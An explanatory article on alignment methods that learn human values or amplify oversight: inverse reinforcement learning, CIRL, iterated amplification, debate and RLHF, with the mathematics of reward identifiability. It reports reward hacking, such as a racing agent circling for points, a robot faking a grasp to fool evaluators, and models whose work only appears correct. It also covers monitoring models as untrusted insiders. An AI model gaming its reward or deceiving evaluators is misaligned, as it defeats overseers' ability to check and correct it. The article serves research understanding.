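# Alignment methods that learn human values or amplify human oversight: what they assume and how they could fail

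## What problem are these four proposals meant to solve?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Developers train a system by scoring the results of its behaviour and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than by writing out the desired behaviour rule by rule. What the system learns therefore depends on the scores. In a board game, the rules determine the score. But for most of what people want from a capable machine, such as sound advice or a safe plan, nobody knows how to write a correct scoring rule, and for some of it even an expert who looks at the finished work cannot tell whether it is good. Four proposals, which researchers put forward between 1998 and 2018, try to supply better scores.

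### How a written objective goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system improves by trial and error. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that makes the total large. Training does this by changing the policy, which is the rule that determines what an agent (here, the system) does in each situation. "Training signal" is the wider term for the labels, scores or comparisons that indicate how well a system is doing during training.

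OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reward function that failed. Researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the system still scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

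The points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people cared about. The proxy works well enough for ordinary players, because the obvious way to hit many targets is to race along the course. A system that searches hard for points also tries things no racer would bother with, and there a high score no longer means progress along the course. Researchers call this Goodhart's law: a measure that tracked something well stops tracking it once people or systems try to raise the measure. The designers could fix one game after seeing the exploit in the lagoon, but for a system working in the open world they would have to foresee every such exploit.

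### Demonstrating, judging, and neither

If people cannot write the objective down, they can still help train the AI, though how much they can contribute depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that a person can demonstrate, tasks that a person can only judge, and tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor judge.

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a robot's gripper to pick up a block. In principle, a system can learn these tasks just by copying people's examples, although it also copies any bias the examples contain.

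Nobody can demonstrate the joint movements a simulated robot needs for a backflip, because its body is so unlike a human one, but anyone can see whether it has flipped. The standard method for tasks of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to the large neural networks of the time. The system first acts randomly. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A second network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict the person's choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the system to raise its predicted score, and the person compares clips of the new behaviour. To save human time, the software picks the pairs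 of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree most.

Human time was the scarce resource. A contractor needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching the system to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and under an hour of one evaluator's time, while the system accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip.

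Chatbots later brought the method into everyday use. After its initial training on text, a language model does not reliably behave as a helpful assistant, and no algorithm can check whether it does. People can write model answers for it to imitate, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that these answers are expensive to produce and don't show how one response compares with another. Rating the model's own answers is quicker and provides that comparison.

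RLHF is still subject to Goodhart's law, because the reward model is itself a proxy, now for human approval, and a system can exploit its errors too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt. In the example, 60 percent of the reward comes from true quality and 40 percent from an irrelevant feature wrongly counted as quality.

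| Answer | Share of outputs before training | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model would do well in a test on ordinary outputs, because it rightly prefers A to B and C hardly ever turns up. But C has the highest reward, so hard optimisation moves the language model towards C. If C displaces the other answers entirely, average quality drops from about 0.74 to 0.4. The numbers in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) are invented, but experiments have produced the same pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger one, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),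 a survey, adds that large models that fail this way usually keep producing work that looks good to whoever evaluates it, so the failure rarely looks like collapse.

New human comparisons can correct some of these errors if the person notices them. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could fix the problem because someone on the team could tell a real grasp from a fake one.

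Some tasks are too large or complex for one person to do, or to understand well enough to judge someone else's work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives as examples making economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers can sometimes wait for results, for instance by watching economic growth for several years, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that arrives years late. In practice, they use a short-term proxy. For example, they might use user satisfaction as a measure of long-term benefit to society, but a system that strongly optimises for satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

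Shah and colleagues give a more everyday example, a legal contract of several thousand pages written by an AI system. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted, and training requires many such checks. A rater who is tired or lacks the expertise may fall back on a rule of thumb such as "longer is better", and the reward model will learn that rule. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states more generally that once models begin to surpass their supervisors, human feedback becomes unreliable and can reward behaviour that only appears correct. Adding raters does not help much if they all miss the same flaw.

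Irving and colleagues compare these levels to classes of problems in the theory of computation. Demonstration corresponds to P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and judging corresponds to NP, the problems whose answers it can check quickly, as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. A weak checker who can question stronger parties can solve some problems that appear harder than those in either class. This is one reason to hope that human judgement can be extended, though people are less dependable checkers than the algorithms in the theorems.

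### The four proposals

Two of the proposals try to learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function the person appears to pursue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the idea in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Andrew Ng then derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

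Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) replaces this observation from a distance with a game between a person and a machine. They share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that in such a game the person may have reason to teach and the machine may have reason to learn, even though nobody programmed in either behavior.

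The other two proposals try to strengthen human judgement. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current model. The model then learns to imitate the answers they produce together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the method in 2018 under the name "iterated amplification" and tried it on five small algorithmic tasks.

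In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues proposed it in the same year, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

The two groups overlap. RLHF belongs partly to both, since it learns a reward function, as IRL does, but from people's judgements of behaviour rather than from how they themselves behave. Its inventors noted in 2017 that it could be seen as a CIRL game in which the person can only state preferences. IRL could also, in principle, extend to tasks beyond human scale. A machine with a model of what someone wanted and how their limits distort their choices could work out what they would choose without those limits. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei thought the required model of human thinking was too complex to specify, and proposed amplification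 as a way to do without it.

### The signal and the system

All four proposals mainly address whether the training signal is correct. Even a correct signal may not produce a system with the intended aims, since a system can score well in training for the wrong reasons. Shah and colleagues call the first problem specification gaming and the second goal misgeneralisation. The boat race was a case of specification gaming, because the signal was flawed in a way the designers did not foresee. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system pursues an unwanted goal in situations unlike those it met in training, and it can occur even if every score was correct. A better judge therefore removes one cause of misalignment but may leave the other.

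### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Strengthening human judgement is central to the paper by Shah and colleagues, which is Google DeepMind's safety plan, published in April 2025. The plan assumes that no fundamental barrier will stop AI systems from surpassing human ability, and concludes that human overseers cannot be the only safeguard. Its first step is "amplified oversight", which others call scalable oversight. These methods let people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. The plan's goal is for a person's feedback on an output to be as good as if that person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. Its main example of a method for achieving this is debate. In the contract case, a second AI system would point to a few suspect lines, and the lawyer would have to judge only those.

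Developers would then train on this feedback and address goal misgeneralisation by looking for situations in which the trained model might still misbehave. As a second line of defence, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. The older idea of learning what people want has a smaller role in the plan. Where raters are biased, developers might model the bias and correct for it. The plan is presented as a research agenda with many open problems, and the research has continued since. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommended the plan as the best statement of their team's overall vision. They wrote that most of the effort on amplified oversight was going into experiments with debate, which the team had not yet published.

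Laboratories use simpler methods on the models they release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described two main classes of alignment training in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In one, a grader, usually another AI system, rewards a model according to how well its actions fit a preference model or a written statement of how it should behave, called a "spec" or "constitution". In the other, developers choose or write training data that encourages good behaviour. Pachocki calls reward-based training very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the graders covered and how the model generalises from them. Anthropic also trains its models towards the values in a written constitution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that crowd workers still help by choosing between outputs, much as the contractors did in 2017.

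Whether laboratories already use scalable oversight depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published the same month, lists training against a constitution among the proposed mechanisms, alongside debate and iterated amplification. Under that broader definition, laboratories already use scalable oversight every day, since they train models against constitutions.

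## How can a machine infer a goal from watching someone act?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. This is harder than copying the actions, but copied actions fit only the situations in which the person took them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as an example. The traffic is different each time, so a car can't just retrace an expert's path. If it had learned how the expert trades speed against distance from other cars, it could choose how to drive in traffic the expert never encountered.

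### The problem and its empty solution

Ng and Russell posed the problem using a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone acting step by step. It has a set of states, such as positions on a map, and a set of actions. For each action a, a table Pₐ lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The machine is given everything except R, a list with one reward for each state.

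In the simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine knows the person's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. To keep the notation short, call whatever action the person takes in each state action 1. Let V be the list of values of the states, where a state's value is the total discounted reward the person can expect from there on. Since that total is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever action 1 leads, V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action ever leads to a better future:

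(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

P₁V is the expected value of the next state after the person's usual action, and PₐV is the expected value after the alternative. The reward in the current state cancels out because the person receives it either way. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that the condition holds exactly when the policy is optimal, so it identifies all the rewards that could explain the behaviour.

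Usually, far too many reward functions fit a person's behavior for a machine to tell which one is right. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who moves from location A to B. The person may like B or dislike A. If the only actions are "go to A" and "go to B", and the person always goes to B, Ng and Russell's condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). A reward of 0 at A and 1 at B satisfies it, and so does −1 at A and 0 at B.

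A reward R of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because V is then zero everywhere and the left side is zero whatever the person does. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal as well. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with the person caring about nothing.

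Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the solutions. Their algorithm caps the size of each reward and maximises the gap in value between the person's action and the next-best action, summed over all states. It also penalises the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. Linear programming can solve the resulting problem quickly. But the rules are heuristics, and nothing in the person's behaviour supports the assumption that most states are worth nothing to them.

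More data doesn't settle which reward the person has, either. Komanduru and Honorio studied a machine that must estimate the transition probabilities from samples. They proved that, with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough for their method to find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal in the real environment. The proof assumes that some reward makes that policy strictly better than the alternatives. Even then, the reward the method finds can differ from the one the person has.

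### Matching results without knowing the reward

Driving involves so many possible situations that giving each state its own reward is impractical. Abbeel and Ng instead describe each state s by k features, φ(s), which are numbers between 0 and 1. One feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a list of k unknown weights.

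For any policy π, they then define the feature expectations

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the policy passes through and E stands for the average over chance. These are the discounted feature counts that the policy builds up in a typical run. The policy's expected total reward is simply w·μ(π). If the machine's feature expectations equal the expert's, it therefore earns as much as the expert under every possible w, including the true one.

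The algorithm begins with a random policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, the algorithm adds it to the collection, and the search for weights repeats. Once no weights give the expert a margin larger than some small ε, a mixture of the collected policies performs within ε of the expert. To follow the mixture, the machine draws one policy at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is limited, and that the number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not the number of states. If the features leave out something the expert cares about, the loss is at worst proportional to the size of what they omit.

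Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. A machine that only has to drive as well as the expert can do without it, but this limitation matters for alignment because the hope is to learn what people want and then pursue it in situations where nobody can demonstrate what to do.

### Tea, coffee and noise

Strict optimality also has an awkward consequence. Someone who sometimes drinks tea and sometimes coffee in the same situation must value the two exactly equally, even if they choose tea four times out of five. Later methods allow for noise. They use a human model, which is an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. For a choice between two options, the usual one is

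P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

P is the probability that the person picks tea, and Δ is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better drink. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either drink, and if β is very large, the person nearly always picks the better one, however small the difference.

Suppose a machine sees someone choose tea over coffee 80 percent of the time. The formula then gives βΔ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. If β is 1, the gap Δ between tea and coffee is 1.39. If β is 4, the gap is 0.35. Observing a thousand more choices would make the 80 percent estimate more precise, but it would still determine only the product of β and Δ.

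If one β covers all of a person's choices, a wrong value does little harm, since it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor and the best action stays the same. Assuming a single β causes errors when people choose more carefully in some matters than in others. Suppose the same person also takes a window seat over a seat by the door 80 percent of the time, but chooses drinks half asleep (β = 1) and seats with care (β = 4). The reward gap is then 1.39 for the drink and 0.35 for the seat, so the person would rather have tea by the door than coffee by the window. A machine that assumed the same β for both choices would conclude that the person had no preference between the two.

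*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies this kind of noise to sequences of actions. Q*(s, a, R) is the total discounted reward the person would get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if R were their reward function. The person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a, R)), where α plays the role of β. With two actions, this is the tea formula, with Δ as the difference between their Q* values.

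Their machine starts with a prior P(R), a judgement of how plausible each reward function is before it has seen anything. After it has watched the person take actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × exp(α × [Q*(s₁, a₁, R) + Q*(s₂, a₂, R) + …]),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and R ranges over the possible reward functions. The full likelihood also divides by the sum over the available actions at each step, so that their probabilities add up to one.

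If the machine assumes that people act noisily, the all-zero reward loses its advantage. That reward makes every action equally likely, so any reward that predicts the person's actions better becomes more probable relative to it as evidence accumulates. The machine ends up with a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer, which suits the problem because the same behaviour can have several explanations. In a four-state example from Ramachandran and Amir, it could be due to a large reward at any of three states. They also show that if the machine must choose one policy, the best choice is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the rewards.

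They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that concentrates each state's reward near zero. Their rule of thumb was thus an assumption about what people tend to want. In simulated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and slightly imperfect experts, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than the older algorithm did, and the policies it learned did better under that reward.

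### Probabilities for whole paths

Modelling noise one action at a time can distort the probabilities of whole routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One branches off at the first junction, while the other two share a road and separate later. A model that applies noise at each junction gives the first route a probability of 50 percent and the others 25 percent each, although the traveller has no reason to prefer any of them.

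Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole paths instead:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·φ(ζ))/Z(θ).

Here ζ is a path, φ(ζ) is the list of its feature totals (such as miles of motorway or number of left turns), and θ is the list of weights to learn. The path's reward is θ·φ(ζ). Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(ζ)) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are now equally likely. With only two paths, the formula becomes the tea formula with β set to 1. It doesn't need a separate β because scaling all the weights in θ has the same effect as changing β.

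The exponential form follows from how Ziebart and colleagues choose among distributions over paths. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the machine to match the feature totals in the demonstrations, but many distributions do that. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. To find θ, the machine compares the drivers' average feature totals with those predicted from its current weights. If the drivers cover more miles of motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops when the totals agree, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies too.

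The path formula is exact only if the outcome of each action is certain, as it nearly is for a turn at a junction. Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that when outcomes depend more on chance, the 2008 method is biased towards risk-seeking, because it counts randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices. A 2010 version by Ziebart and others counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

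### What inferred rewards are good for

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. Given the start and end of 7,403 trips that it had not trained on, the model predicted routes that shared an average of 78.79 percent of their distance with the real ones. For 52.98 percent of the trips, the match was at least 90 percent. A model that always picked the fastest route scored 72.38 and 43.12 percent on the same two measures. Travel time alone therefore predicted most of the distance the drivers covered, but the inferred preferences improved the predictions.

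Google has since used the approach on a far larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent worldwide. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

Road networks change slowly, so these results are weak evidence about whether a learned reward still works when circumstances change. Fu and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. They first used adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's while the robot learns to make the two harder to tell apart. When the researchers disabled two of the robot's legs, the robot failed completely. They then trained a version of the method that separates the reward from the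 effects of the robot's own body and surroundings. With that reward, the disabled robot learned a new crawling gait. Rawat and Rust, who recount the experiment, add that the supporting proof covers only environments without randomness and rewards that depend on the state but not on the action.

### Comparisons, text and economics

The reward model in RLHF also contains a human model, because it uses the tea formula with clips or chatbot answers in place of drinks. If it scores answers x and y as r(x) and r(y), it predicts that a rater will prefer x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))). If raters prefer one answer to another 80 percent of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model scores it 1.39 points higher, the same gap as with tea when β is 1.

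This makes reward modelling the most familiar use of the mathematics of IRL in language models. IRL from demonstrations can also be applied to text. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. An action only adds to the text, so the machine knows the transition probabilities exactly. Training a model to reproduce people's answers fragment by fragment is copying, whereas an IRL method would look for a reward that scores those answers above the model's own, and then train the model on that reward.

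Text can also help to explain people's choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used an adversarial form of IRL to infer the preferences of people reading serial fiction online. Neural networks took the text of the chapters as part of the state, and the actions were readers' decisions to continue or leave. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to predict what would happen if the publisher moved its paywalls. Their method could handle prose without anyone first reducing it to a short list of features.

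Economists began working on the same problem earlier. Since the 1980s, they have used dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of decisions and predict how people would respond to a new policy. One such model of Danish car owners predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Rawat and Rust show that the standard economic model and the 2010 version of maximum entropy IRL give the same choice probabilities.

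The two fields disagree about where the noise comes from. Ramachandran and Amir treat the mornings when the tea drinker has coffee as errors. In the economists' models, the person always chooses optimally, but based on things the observer can't see, so on those mornings they really did want coffee. Both readings fit the data equally well, but they have different implications for a machine that makes the drinks. Always serving tea helps the person if the coffee was a mistake, but gets the order wrong one day in five if they really wanted it.

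### Assumptions about the person

These methods usually assume that the person has one fixed reward function. Shehab and colleagues relax this assumption with an algorithm that looks for the explanation of someone's behaviour with the fewest changes in reward. In small simulated worlds, it recovered rewards that other methods missed or blurred. But allowing the reward to change makes the basic ambiguity worse, because the reward could now be different at every step.

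The choices must also reflect the reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume the expert is trying to collect as much reward as possible and isn't experimenting. Someone who orders coffee to find out whether they like it breaks this assumption, and so does someone who acts unusually to teach the machine.

Finally, the machine needs a correct model of the person, covering both what they believe and how reliably they choose. Most methods assume that people correctly predict the consequences of their actions. If a customer orders tea because they wrongly think the café has run out of coffee, a machine using such a method will infer that they prefer tea. Even with a correct model, many rewards can remain consistent with the person's behaviour, as later proofs confirm.

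Researchers can sometimes get around this. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whom Rawat and Rust cite, found that professional tennis players choose where to serve partly based on mistaken beliefs about what will win. The researchers could estimate those beliefs because they could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. In IRL, the reward is unknown, so researchers have to assume the beliefs instead.

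## Why does behaviour alone not reveal what a person values?

An IRL method needs a human model before it can infer anything, and no simple human model describes people correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine cannot learn both the human model and a person's values from the same behaviour without further assumptions, even if it has observed enough to predict the person's every action.

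### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the machine is given π exactly and must infer which compatible pair is correct.

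Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose someone loses a game of chess after leaving their queen where the opponent can take it. Most onlookers would say that the player wanted to win and overlooked the threat. But perhaps the player wanted to lose and gave the queen away on purpose. Watching more games seems likely to settle the matter, since someone who wants to lose should not defend the queen in other positions. It doesn't settle it, because the planner can be as strange as the reward. Let R be a reward for winning and p the planner of a mediocre player. Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that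 −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R).

A chess player who wants to lose but is bad at losing could play exactly like a mediocre player who wants to win. Their moves would match in every position, including positions that never came up. Similarly, a rational planner with the reward R plays the same flawless chess as an anti-rational planner that has the reward −R and always picks the worst move for its own goal.

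A machine designed to help these players would have to do opposite things for them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret, the amount by which a policy's total reward falls short of the best possible. They apply a result by Tom Everitt and others that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest that any policy could have under any reward function. The person's behaviour does not rule out that reward function.

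### Why the simplest explanation can be absurd

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simpler ones. The explanation that a player wants to lose but is very bad at it seems contrived, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity would exclude such explanations. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

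No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program that produces the pair needs only one more short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", to produce the policy. But a few lines of code are enough to build each of these pairs from the policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and moves by habit |
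| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves, blunders included |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Hates these moves and always does what they hate most |

All three are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish R from −R, because changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) only adds two minus signs.

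A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid but not how much of each price was a mistake, and people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation, so the claim that it is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The tie between R and −R does not depend on this conjecture.

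Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible. Penalising slow programs does not remove the absurd pairs. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward does not remove them either, because each pair in the table already has at least one part that is as simple as possible.

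### Ambiguity under a correct human model

Even if the machine has the right model of the human, many reward functions can still fit the data. This is the problem of identifiability, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other using three kinds of change. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The third, potential shaping, adds rewards and penalties that cancel out over time.

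Potential shaping could, for example, add 90 points to a reward function for entering a café and deduct 100 points for leaving it one step later. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the deduction is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points on entry. The bonus and the deduction therefore cancel and never affect a choice, and they would still cancel if both were a thousand times larger.

If people choose noisily and the machine models the noise correctly, any errors in the reward it infers are harmless in the environment where it observed the person, because the reward still ranks every policy there correctly. Perfectly optimal behaviour is less informative, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the others differently.

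A person's mistakes can also help reveal what they value, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they make. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two prizes of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one it is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger prize, so a machine that knows about the optimism can learn which prize is larger.

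### Small errors in the human model

Suppose instead that the machine gets the person's discount factor slightly wrong and uses 0.91. The café payments no longer cancel, because 90 − 0.91 × 100 = −1. If the payments are a thousand times larger, the remainder is −1,000, which can outweigh everything else in the reward function. These payments don't affect the person's behaviour, so the data can't rule out payments of any size.

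Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. A distance of 0.5 means the two functions are nearly unrelated. For the standard human models, any error in the discount factor or in the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. But an error in the overall noise level β does not change the ranking of policies.

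These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions that the machine could confuse is enough to break the guarantee, even if most cases turn out well. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions the machine considers might help, provided the true one is still among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small difference between a real person and the assumed model can lead the machine to infer a hugely wrong reward. But their proof requires the person to behave oddly at exactly the actions in the data set and nowhere else, which they think is unlikely in practice.

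The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an option that has become less attractive must never become more attractive again. Raising the reward of chocolate, for instance, should not make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's behaviour diverges from the assumed model, and c how sharply the behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Every improvement in the human model then tightens the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

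They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer from their play where the pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that modelled them as near-optimal pilots put the pad in the wrong place. The error shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards a model trained to imitate the players. They saw no sign of small modelling errors causing large mistakes.

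The results are compatible because the two groups assume very different amounts of prior knowledge about what the person wants. In Lunar Lander, the machine was given the fact that the players wanted to land on a pad and lacked only one number, the pad's position. Skalse and Abate let the person want anything. Learning human values in general is closer to their case than to the game. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that people will never realistically eliminate ambiguity or misspecification from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains.

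### Old behaviour and new situations

An inferred reward can fit everything a person has done and still fail when circumstances change. Suppose someone is willing to bet on a coin toss. A reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails explains this just as well as a reward of 0 for heads and 1 for tails, since both make the bet worth 0.5 on average if the coin is fair. The difference matters when someone offers a choice between two biased coins. Hong and colleagues don't guarantee how well a machine would perform with its inferred reward in an unknown environment, because some environments greatly magnify small errors.

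Knowing the goal would not remove this problem, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows for AI agents. The paper imagines a medical AI that wants patients to recover and chooses between two treatments. The AI has correctly learned that the first works for 40 percent of patients and the second for 60 percent, and how often each result occurs alongside good blood pressure. Now every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the good level. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that agree exactly on all the earlier data. In one, the treatments will now succeed in 20 and 80 percent of cases, and in the other, in 80 and 40 percent. The AI could have either model, so an observer who has seen only its past choices and their results can't tell which treatment it will pick.

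In some cases, past behaviour still lets an observer rule out at least one decision in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, though their medical example does not meet it.

Watching someone in many different environments can also reduce ordinary ambiguity about what they value. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a machine that saw optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments could in principle eliminate the troublesome part of this ambiguity. But it still could not separate the planner from the reward, because a player who wants to win and one who wants to lose but is hopeless at it would behave identically in every environment.

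### Learning biases where the goal is known

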